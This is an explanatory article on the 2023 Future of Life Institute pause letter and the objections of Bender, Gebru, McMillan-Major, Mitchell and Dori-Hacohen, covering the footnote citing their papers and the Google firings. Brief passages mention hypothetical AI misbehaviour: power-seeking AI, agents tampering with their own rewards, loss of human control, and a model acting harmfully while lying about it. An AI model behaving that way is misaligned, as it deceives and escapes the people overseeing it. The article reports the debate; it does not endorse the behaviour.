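# Objections to the 2023 AI pause letter from the AI ethics researchers it cited

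## What was the 2023 pause letter, and who objected to it?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter published in late March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released earlier that month. They cited twelve books and papers to support their warning, and within days some of the researchers they had cited objected publicly. Four of these researchers, who had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues), a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, published a joint reply on 31 March, here called the counter-statement. Another, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, gave her objections to Reuters.

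GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a lecture based on the paper, Bender (2022) described the training task as string prediction, in which the system guesses the next word or a missing one. The title calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" because, in the authors' view, it joins word sequences by probability, without reference to what they mean.

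The dispute was between two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is research and advocacy focused on the social harms of AI systems in use, such as bias, labor abuse and concentrated power. AI safety focuses on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. Many people in AI safety worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The four authors belong to AI ethics, and they linked FLI to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Dori-Hacohen fits this division less neatly because her cited paper is about existential risk.

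### What the signatories asked for

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published it on 28 March, according to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which hosted the counter-statement. A day later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May, and FLI's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The early counts need some caution because PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a Vice report that several signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI later began checking new names.

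The genuine signatories still included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture; and several DeepMind researchers. Musk drew most of the attention, partly because he helped fund FLI. PC Gamer put the Musk Foundation's gift for 2021 at about €3.5 million, the largest from any listed donor. Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, first described the foundation as FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to "major". FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

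The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is roughly 600 words long without the notes. It warns of the risks of AI systems that can compete with human intelligence, and of an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their makers cannot understand, predict or reliably control. It then asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. Only the first two questions concern things that people could already see happening, or beginning to happen, in 2023. The letter treats all four together and concludes that unelected technology leaders must not decide such matters.

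The drafters also cited OpenAI's own statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. They said that point had arrived.

The letter's main demand was that all laboratories immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not pause quickly. GPT-4 was the letter's only point of comparison. The drafters set no amount of computation or test score that a laboratory could use to tell whether a planned system fell under the pause.

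Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. A system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the demanding standard of proof used in criminal trials. In a note, the drafters claim ample legal precedent for this standard, but their example, the OECD's AI principles, only rules out an "unreasonable safety risk", a much easier condition to meet.

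The drafters took care to say that they did not want to halt AI development in general. Research could continue, with its effort redirected toward making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, among other qualities. In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on a system of governance that would contain at least:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
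- provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic and help trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical AI safety research;
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

None of these recommendations depends on the pause, and most would make sense even to someone who thought the talk of nonhuman minds absurd. The four researchers who wrote the counter-statement agreed with some of them, and said they had proposed one, watermarking, in 2021. FLI published a separate paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April, after the letter.

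### How the first footnote works

The cited researchers became involved through the first of the letter's five notes. It is attached to the opening sentence, where the drafters warn of profound risks from AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" and cite "extensive research" as proof. The note lists twelve works alphabetically, without pointing to specific passages or indicating which part of the claim each work supports.

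Four of the twelve are books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Russell and Tegmark, who is FLI's president, also signed the letter. Another four are AI safety papers. Joseph Carlsmith asks whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and Michael Cohen and colleagues write about advanced agents that interfere with the source of their own rewards. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose a way to analyze existential risk in AI research, and Richard Ngo examines the problem of aligning deep learning systems with human aims.

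The rest of the list is about AI that already existed or was expected soon. It includes the parrots paper and a survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues of the ethical and social risks of language models. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how such models might affect the labor market. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Benjamin Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, considered how AI well short of human intelligence could worsen other threats to humanity.

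So a single sentence cites works whose authors disagree about what the danger is. It makes two claims, that AI systems have human-competitive intelligence and that they can pose profound risks. A scholar may believe that language models do serious damage while denying that they have anything like human intelligence, but citing her work for the whole sentence implies that she accepts both claims. Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone meant claiming that they endorsed that sentence, though not the rest of the letter. Gebru complained early on that the parrots paper had warned against claims like the one about human-competitive intelligence, as Computing reported in *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

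In a separate note, the drafters cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of early experiments with the same model, to support the further claim that AI systems of 2023 were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". That note does not cite the parrots paper or Dori-Hacohen's, so the drafters were not using the objectors' work as evidence of what GPT-4 could do. A reader could easily miss this distinction because "human-competitive" appears twice in three paragraphs.

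### The five objectors

Some press reports placed all four authors of the counter-statement at DAIR, because the institute published it. Their careers were more scattered than that.

Timnit Gebru founded DAIR and had earlier co-founded Black in AI, as the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure noted in an interview with her. Before founding DAIR, she co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She first became known for a study with Joy Buolamwini showing that commercial facial analysis systems made more errors on women and on people with darker skin.

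Emily M. Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she had taught since 2003 and ran the computational linguistics laboratory, according to *Emily Bender*, a profile by the privacy research group EPIC. Angelina McMillan-Major, from the same university, was a doctoral student in computational linguistics who expected to finish in June 2022, according to her curriculum vitae (McMillan-Major, 2020). Society + Technology at UW, a university program, later introduced her as a computational linguist at the university's Language Learning Center, where she works on documenting endangered languages.

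Margaret Mitchell, one of the letter's sharpest critics, had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. By March 2023 she was chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models.

Dori-Hacohen was an assistant professor at the University of Connecticut, where her laboratory studied misinformation and disinformation. She had no part in the parrots paper or the counter-statement. She made her objections public in an interview with Reuters, and they drew on a different paper.

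The four had been campaigning on the subject before FLI's letter. On 17 March, eleven days before it appeared, they held an online event to look back on the two years since their paper came out. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023) puts the attendance at 3,300.

### The paper, Google and the "listed" authors

The parrots paper was famous before most people could read it because of what happened at Google. It grew out of private Twitter messages between Bender and Gebru, who still worked at Google. Others joined, four of them from Google, and in October 2020 the seven authors submitted a survey of the risks of ever larger language models to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. According to Bender, the paper had already cleared Google's internal approval process.

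In late November, Google asked Gebru to either retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Both sides confirm that the company wanted the paper withdrawn, Fortune (2020) reported, but they disagree about what happened next.

Gebru set out her grievance in an email to an internal list for women and their allies. The newsletter Platformer printed the email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Her manager's manager had called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. When she asked what was wrong with it, she learned that her manager could read her a confidential document, but she could not know who had contributed to it. She wrote a detailed response, which she said nobody engaged with. She then gave the company conditions and proposed discussing the matter after her vacation. On 2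 December she announced that Google had forced her out. "I hadn't resigned", she wrote on Twitter, in a post quoted by the Australian magazine Information Age.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the paper was shared a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks, and was submitted before the reviewers had responded. They then found that it didn't meet the company's standards because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru made several demands, including the names of everyone he and a colleague had consulted, and wrote that if they weren't met she would leave and work on an end date. Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation.

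The two accounts overlap. Gebru had set conditions and had raised the question of a last day herself, as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) recounts, but Google picked the day. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, a senior manager, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because of her message to the internal list. Gebru had said she might leave if her terms were refused, but she lost her access before she had named a date, so she had some grounds for calling it a dismissal. Dean's complaint about the quality of the paper looks overstated. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft and found 128 references and some discussion of the efforts he called missing, which Gebru and her co-authors judged insufficient.

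Nobody disputes that Google fired Mitchell, on 19 February 2021. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported Google's explanation that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. A source told Axios that she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment.

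When the final text of the paper was due on 22 January 2021, Gebru had left Google but Mitchell had not, and Google still did not allow authors with a Google affiliation to appear on it. Gebru signed under Black in AI, and Mitchell appears fourth on the published paper under a joke name, "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". FLI's footnote lists her as "Shmitchell, S." The other three Google researchers, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, are missing from the byline, though Bender credited them in her 2022 lecture. The reply to FLI is titled *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* because the four people who signed it did not claim to speak for the other three.

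## What did the cited researchers object to?

Emily Bender gave the most detailed answer, going through the pause letter paragraph by paragraph on Twitter shortly before she and her three co-authors published the counter-statement. Computing quoted her description of the letter as "just dripping with AI hype". The objectors use "AI hype" to mean claims, hopeful or fearful, that exaggerate what AI systems can do. Bender accepted much of the letter, though her scornful tone throughout makes this easy to miss.

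### Bender's thread

Bender began with FLI's ties to longtermism and the footnote citing her own paper, then turned to the letter's warning about a race to build digital minds beyond anyone's understanding or control. She agreed that there was a race, but wrote that nobody had built a digital mind or was in the process of building one. Companies could control ChatGPT and similar systems easily enough, she argued, by not setting them up for anyone to use as a source of text that looks like information. She granted that researchers had open questions about how deep neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but thought they could study those questions much better if the laboratories were open about their training data, model architecture and training methods.

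The drafters use "control" to mean a developer's ability to determine what a trained system will do, while Bender uses it to mean a company's ability to decide what to release. Both can be right, since a company that can't predict a model's outputs can still keep the model from the public. Her reply doesn't remove the drafters' worry, but it identifies a decision they didn't address, because they asked laboratories to stop training new systems and didn't mention withdrawing existing ones.

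Bender was glad that one of the letter's four questions about what we should let machines do concerned propaganda and untruth. She called the other three, about jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control, "unhinged", a word that Reuters quoted, and she thought such talk helped companies sell their products. She and her co-authors soon spoke up for artists and gig workers, so she can't have thought it absurd to worry about people's livelihoods. In the question about jobs, she was presumably objecting to the idea that machines could do *all* of them.

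She wrote very little about the pause. She compared it to a truce among the labs and wondered whether people who believe they are really building AI might consider it if it were put that way. She then reminded readers that she and her co-authors had warned in late 2020 against rushing toward ever larger language models without considering the risks. They were concerned about the concentration of power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, damage to the information people rely on, and environmental damage from heavy energy use, and never about overly powerful AI.

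The drafters had also listed qualities that researchers should work on in existing systems. Bender accepted "accurate", "transparent" and "interpretable", and would accept "safe" depending on what the drafters imagined was unsafe. She took "aligned" for a codeword for fantasies about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can match people at almost any task, and thought "loyal" suggested an autonomous, sentient being. She seems to have accepted words for properties that an engineer could check in a program and distrusted words that imply a will. She was probably too quick to dismiss "aligned". *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's April policy brief, describes alignment research as work on making systems perform in accordance with people's expectations, intentions and values, which one can want from a chatbot without believing in AGI.

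Bender ended by telling policymakers not to waste their time on "the fantasies of the techbros" and to listen instead to people who study how corporations and governments use technology and stories about AI to concentrate power. She named several scholars, including Ruha Benjamin, Safiya Noble and Gebru, and two journalists, Karen Hao and Billy Perrigo. The drafters' second note cites Perrigo's Time article about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, urging caution on AI.

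### Mitchell's remarks, and Dori-Hacohen's

Mitchell raised a practical problem that Bender had passed over. She told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied the same day with *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff wrote that most researchers treat the total computation used in training as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but they gave no number. They also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which could just as well refer to the size of the model as to the computation used to train it.

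GPT-4 was also a difficult limit to apply because OpenAI had not published how much computation it took, so rival laboratories could only have guessed at the amount they must not exceed. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute had to use an estimate from Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. He put the figure at roughly eight times that of the next closest model.

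The gap was wide enough that few laboratories were likely to cross the line by accident within six months, so I don't think Mitchell's point was fatal to the pause. But it did expose a flaw in the drafting, which the disclosure the objectors demanded would have helped to fix.

Her other complaint was about priorities. She said that by treating "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", the letter's drafters asserted a set of priorities and a narrative about AI that benefited FLI's supporters. She doesn't specify the benefit in the remarks Reuters printed, but it might be money, attention or influence. She also said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." People whom AI systems already treat worse than others will find it hard to rank that harm below one that may never happen.

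Dori-Hacohen raised different objections with the same reporter. As in her cited paper, she took existential risk seriously but said AI could pose it before reaching human level. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed. Common Cause, a civil society group, and others had documented a rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought the company, and Twitter was about to charge for access to its research data. Dori-Hacohen said this had directly affected her laboratory's work. Her complaint about Musk is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

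### The argument of the counter-statement

In the joint reply that DAIR published, the four authors agree with some of the letter's recommendations but argue that fearmongering and AI hype overshadow them, because the drafters steer the discussion toward the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds".

They first argue that such language exaggerates what the systems can do. They regard this exaggeration as harmful in itself, as well as inaccurate. In the complaint that Computing reported, Gebru had ranked its effects among the biggest harms of large language models.

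The researchers argue that describing AI systems as having minds is harmful because it deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the text, and so lures them into trusting the outputs of systems like ChatGPT uncritically. Bender explained the psychology a few days later in a radio interview, Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023). She said that we associate language with other people and understand it by imagining the mind behind it, and we do this even when the text comes from a program that picks likely next words. She calls the output "noninformation", and it is more dangerous when it is plausible, because people who sincerely ask a chatbot a question usually can't check the reply.

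Bender thought the term "artificial intelligence" made matters worse. She preferred Stefano Quintarelli's alternative, "systematic approaches to learning algorithms and machine inferences", because it shortens to SALAMI and nobody would ask whether a SALAMI has feelings. *Media*, her list of her public writing and interviews, includes a January 2026 essay on the same subject, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, written with Nanna Inie.

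I find this step only partly convincing as a criticism of the pause letter. By Bender's own account, fluent text is enough to make people imagine a mind behind it, even if they never read an open letter. Talk of "digital minds" may well strengthen the illusion by confirming that impression. But the drafters also wrote that nobody could predict or reliably control these systems, and asked for work to make them more accurate. A reader could come away trusting ChatGPT less, a possibility the four authors do not consider.

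The researchers' objection about responsibility is stronger. If people picture the machine as an agent, they may blame it instead of the people who built it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", the researchers write. In her thread, Bender had already criticized the drafters' phrase "AI-caused harm" because it sounds as if nobody had decided to deploy anything. Their reference to "disruptions" that "AI will cause" has the same problem. But the drafters did not leave people out entirely, since they also criticized the laboratories' race and the power of technology leaders.

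The letter's drafters hoped to give society a chance "to adapt", and the cited researchers took this to mean that the technology's future was already settled. They answer that the race toward ever larger systems is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They argue that companies choose to race for profit, so regulation can change what they do. Gebru made the same point in May in a Guardian interview that Fortune (2023) relayed, where she called the boom a gold rush and said that humans decide whether any of this should happen.

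This reading of the letter is ungenerous, since nobody asks for a moratorium on something they think is inevitable. The drafters even listed technologies that society had paused before, though the objectors were appalled to find eugenics among them. But the two sides do explain the race between laboratories differently. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested in its FAQs that the laboratories would like a pause themselves and might carry on only because of competitive pressure, so a public commitment by all of them would bring relief. Someone who believes this will seek an agreement among the laboratories. The objectors think the companies are pursuing profit, and they want rules imposed from outside. FLI moved some way toward their position in its April brief, where it wrote of shifting "profit incentives" through liability.

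Finally, the researchers agree with the drafters that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions about AI, but they also rule out academics who are enjoying an "AI summer" and largely depend on Silicon Valley for money. This matters because the drafters wanted the laboratories and independent experts to write the safety protocols. The researchers want a say for the people most affected by AI systems: immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers who develop PTSD from filtering the outputs of generative systems, artists whose work is taken by companies, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

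They do not explain how these people would get a say, whether through seats on a regulator, consultation, collective bargaining or something else. The list includes border control and the policing of women's dress, which don't depend on a chatbot, let alone one more powerful than GPT-4. The objectors were thinking about automated systems in general, not just the largest models the drafters had in mind.

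### What they wanted in place of digital minds

The objectors argued that people should always be able to tell when they encounter synthetic media, meaning machine-generated text, images or sound. They wanted companies to be required to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Those who build AI systems should be accountable for their products' outputs, and the companies that build and deploy the tools should be responsible for making them safe. The objectors also wanted regulators to prevent exploitative labor practices. The table compares the pause letter's demands with what the objectors wrote or said about them in late March 2023.

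| The drafters' demand | The objectors' answer |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No verdict in the counter-statement. Bender likened it to a truce, and Mitchell asked what "more powerful" meant. |
| Shared safety protocols from laboratories and independent experts | The people most affected should have a say. |
| New regulatory authorities for AI | No specific answer, though they want binding regulation. |
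| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | No specific answer. They want disclosure of training data and architecture. |
| Provenance and watermarking | Agreed. They had proposed it in 2021. |
| Auditing and certification | No specific answer. |
| Liability for AI-caused harm | Agreed, if it falls on people and companies. |
| Public funding for technical AI safety research | Bender wanted public funding but would put fields outside computer science first. |
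| Institutions to cope with the disruption that AI will cause | They blamed companies and investors, and refused to "adapt" to their priorities. |
| No demand on working conditions in the AI industry | Regulation against exploitative labor practices. |

Watermarking is the clearest point of agreement, but the objectors accepted only half of the letter's demand. Their counter-statement quotes it as far as the word "synthetic" and leaves out the tracking of leaked models. Labeling synthetic media protects the public, while tracking leaks mainly protects the company that owns the model.

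Bender told Marketplace that no rule required anyone to watermark or tag synthetic text. In its April brief, FLI called for standards on the provenance of digital content and for more laws like California's, which requires disclosure when a person is dealing with a bot. Mitchell (2024) said in *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, that visible watermarks were quite possible, but that invisible ones that survive various alterations were still an open research problem.

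The two sides were closer on liability than the thread suggests. Bender insisted that it "should clearly rest with people & corporations", and the letter's drafters had not specified where it should rest. But in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, Future of Life Institute staff had recommended strict liability for general-purpose and high-risk AI systems in the *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability*, a response to a proposed EU law. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The proposal would have placed liability on the "operator", a broad term that could include the provider, the importer or even the user.

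The Future of Life Institute's April brief was more pointed, calling at a minimum for strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, shared with the firms that deploy them where the developer had authorized the use. That is at least as hard on builders as anything in the counter-statement, which calls for accountability without giving a legal standard. Yet in the same passage FLI's staff ask whether a harmful decision might be the fault of the developer, the deployer, the owner, the user "or the AI system itself". Bender could have cited that line to support her criticism. The two sides differed mostly in how they described liability, which matters only if it changes who pays.

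The two sides disagree more deeply about research funding, because money spent on one field can't go to another. Bender wanted to give priority to fields outside computer science that study the effects of these systems. In its brief, FLI said that only about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on making AI safe and aligned, and asked that at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory go to technical safety projects. The objectors also differed among themselves. In her testimony, Mitchell asked for public money for assessments of social impact, as Bender might also have done, but she also wanted substantial funding for technical work, including research on privacy, watermarking and how training data shapes a model's behavior.

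The objectors go furthest beyond FLI on disclosure and labor. The drafters wanted systems to be more transparent but did not ask companies to disclose what the systems were trained on. FLI's brief opens with a complaint from Catelijne Muller, a member of an EU expert group on AI, that "we don't know" what the systems are trained on, yet none of its seven recommendations would make companies publish this information. The brief also contains nothing for the workers who filter outputs.

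### No verdict on the pause

The researchers never say in their counter-statement whether laboratories should stop training larger models. They mention the proposed moratorium only in their opening sentence. When they write near the end that "it is indeed time to act", they mean acting against the companies' exploitative practices.

The objectors had some reason to consider the pause irrelevant, since even full compliance would have left most of the harms they listed in place. The pause would have applied only to training, and the Future of Life Institute confirmed in its FAQs that systems already on the market could stay in use. ChatGPT would have continued to produce text, and governments could have kept their border systems.

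They also had reason not to oppose the pause. In their 2021 paper they warned about ever larger language models, and the pause was meant to stop developers from making them larger for a while. I suspect they did not want to endorse a measure that came with a story they thought false and dangerous, but they do not say so.

The cited researchers disagreed with the letter about what the danger is and which dangers come first, much more than about whether anyone should restrain the companies. If FLI had asked for the same six-month pause because companies were taking people's data, wasting energy and gathering too much power, most of the counter-statement would not have applied. The researchers would have had nearly as much to object to if FLI had dropped the pause and asked only for labels and disclosure, but kept its warnings about digital minds.

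The disagreement still matters in practice, because each side's view of the problem determines who should be restrained and when the restraint can end. A laboratory could meet the letter's demands with a well-controlled model and still leave the objectors dissatisfied, if it had built the model from other people's work and treated its workers badly. If it instead documented the model fully, labeled its outputs and treated its workers decently, it could go a long way toward meeting the objectors' demands even with a model far more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have satisfied the letter's supporters.

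Mitchell later argued that the gap was smaller than this. In September 2024 she told the senators that people disagreed about whether to put current harms or long-term existential risk first, but that "the solutions are largely the same". She reasoned that a model is most likely to do something harmful, whether discriminating or setting off weapons while lying about it, when its training data contains something similar. She therefore argued that developers should test which data leads to which behavior, and repeat the tests as they increase a model's size. This works for dangerous behavior that a model picks up from examples, but would offer less protection against any that has no close match in its data. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can behave in ways that have no such match.

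She was also willing to consider stopping some projects altogether. She told the senators that background research and an analysis of harms can show whether a technology should be "released or developed at all". In February 2025, she and three colleagues applied that idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue against building agents that act with no human control. They call for more restraint on these agents than the pause letter did, and the paper's title includes no time limit.

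## Did the letter misrepresent the papers it cited?

A footnote to the letter's opening sentence drew these researchers into the dispute. In that sentence, the drafters at the Future of Life Institute wrote that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and that "extensive research" had shown this and leading laboratories acknowledged it. Gebru protested that the drafters were saying "the opposite" of what she and her co-authors had written. Bender objected more narrowly, writing in her thread that the parrots paper was about large language models, not hypothetical systems with human-competitive intelligence.

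The word "can" gives the sentence two possible meanings. The drafters might have meant that existing systems already compete with human intelligence and are dangerous, or that systems would be dangerous if they reached that level. They probably meant both, since the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" and that it expected much stronger ones. So a cited work could support the sentence with evidence about existing human-competitive systems, or with reasons to fear future ones. A work that finds serious harm in much less capable systems supports only the part about profound risks.

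### What the parrots paper argues

Bender and her co-authors wrote for researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and asked whether language models can be too big. The models had grown quickly, from BERT's 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) in 2019 to Switch-C's 1.57 trillion in 2021.

Bender and her co-authors start with the emissions and expense of building ever larger language models. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The 284 tonnes included an automated search for the best design, which an ordinary training run doesn't need. Strubell's team estimated that training a basic BERT model used about as much energy as a flight across America. They also estimated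 that a gain of 0.1 points on a standard translation score cost about $150,000 in computing, which shuts poorer institutions out of the research. Bender and her co-authors then ask who is harmed and who benefits. People in the Maldives and in flooded parts of Sudan bear the effects of climate change, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is at least as concerned with the training data. It argues that even a very large sample of the internet can leave out many people's views, because the sample gets narrower at every stage. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off the big platforms, and crawlers are less likely to find the smaller sites where they go instead. Engineers then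 filter the results. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which probably removed a good deal of writing by LGBTQ people as well as pornography.

A language model picks up the prejudices in its training text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites findings that BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that models like GPT-3 can produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. Audits catch only some of this, because auditors have to know in advance which groups to test for, and automated toxicity scorers may rate a sentence as toxic just because it names a marginalized group. The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for when a dataset is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards. It recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more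 data than that budget will cover.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot only after these points. It argues that a language model learns from the form of language alone, and that any meaning in its output comes from readers, who habitually imagine a mind behind the text, a habit Bender later described on the radio. The paper discounts high scores on tests of language understanding because other researchers had shown that the models were exploiting accidental clues in the test questions. Whether the paper was right about this, for the models of 2021 or for later ones, is a separate question from whether the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited it fairly.

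"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes several harms that come from fluent text that no one is accountable for. Extremists could fill a message board with such text to persuade recruits that many people share their views. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. That was a short phrase, and the paper warns that in longer passages a fluent translation may hide signs of an error.

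Their recommendations are mostly about planning. They want researchers to weigh the costs before starting, consult the people a system could harm, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The four later said they had proposed watermarking, but in the paper they raise it as a question. They do so while discussing how to avoid the harms of synthetic text and still keep the benefits of large models for automatic captioning, which can help deaf people.

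### Was Gebru right about "the opposite"?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not show that language models have human-competitive intelligence, and it denies outright that they understand language. Gebru had good reason to object to the citation if the letter's opening sentence was about existing systems, but if it was about future ones, the paper is mostly irrelevant.

But Gebru was wrong if she meant the whole sentence. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns in its conclusion that applications meant to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", and it calls work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development". That warning seems close to the letter's claim about profound risks to society. Gebru also overstated how much of the paper is about AI hype. The paper does say that hype can mislead the public and researchers, and it has a section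 on the research effort that hype misdirects. But in its closing list of dangers, the harm comes from people who mistake a machine's output for the words of someone accountable.

Bender's distinction between language models and AI systems is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 is a large language model and the pause was meant for its successors. The two sides were often talking about the same technology but disagreed about how to describe it.

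A defender of the footnote might answer that if weak models do this much damage, stronger ones will do more. That is a fair inference for some of the paper's concerns, since energy use rises with size and the authors cite evidence that larger models are more likely to reveal personal information from their training data. It doesn't work for the parrot argument, which is about the danger of a machine that seems to understand but doesn't. A machine that did understand would bring other dangers, which the authors don't discuss.

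This citation would have fit much better further down, where the drafters describe the pause as a step back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". That sentence has no footnote, although Bender and her co-authors had asked their field to "take a step back" from ever larger models two years earlier.

### Dori-Hacohen's paper on AI and catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is much closer to the letter's subject. They accept that existential risks are worth reducing even if the chance of catastrophe is small. They don't deny that AGI could be one of the causes, but they aim to show that AI can contribute to such a catastrophe without AGI.

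They rely on the idea of an existential risk factor, which they take from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead governments to build or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for risk factors in "near-term AI", meaning systems that already exist or that developers are building with a clear path to release. These are the main routes they trace:

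| Effect of existing or near-term AI | How it could contribute to a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| More rivalry between states, partly through cyberwarfare | A nuclear first strike or the use of biological weapons becomes more likely, and governments neglect other dangers |
| Misinformation and polarization on social media | The public and politicians respond badly to a pandemic or to climate change |
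| Cheap mass surveillance | A repressive regime could become global and permanent |
| More power for technology companies | Lobbying weakens political decisions, including those about existential risks |
| Better tools for molecular biology | Someone could use them to design a dangerous pathogen |
| Energy use in training | Carbon emissions rise |

The pandemic route begins with social media companies, which use AI to choose what each person sees and tune it to hold attention because they sell advertising. Content that makes people angry holds attention, so the software promotes it, and false stories spread among people who already distrust one another. When a disease arrives, governments need the public to accept quarantine, masks and vaccines. Misinformation got in the way of this during COVID-19, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear the same failure with a deadlier disease. This chain requires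 only a recommendation system that predicts clicks, not the kind of intelligence the letter's drafters feared.

Some of the other routes are less convincing. The direct effect of training on the climate looks much too small to belong in a paper about existential risk. The paper cites an estimate that the whole technology industry produced 3% to 3.6% of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, and training AI models accounted for only part of that. It also repeats Strubell's estimate, rounded up to 300 tonnes, without mentioning that the figure was so high because it included the search for a model design.

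"Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor" proposes a hypothesis. It gives no probabilities and calls any ranking of the routes "speculative at best". It singles out rivalry between states for further research because that rivalry bears on five of the six sources of risk in its diagram, including unaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose aims conflict with ours. The paper warns that developers in an arms race might neglect safety, and that the result could be disastrous if the habit lasted until someone built AGI. The letter's drafters had much the same worry.

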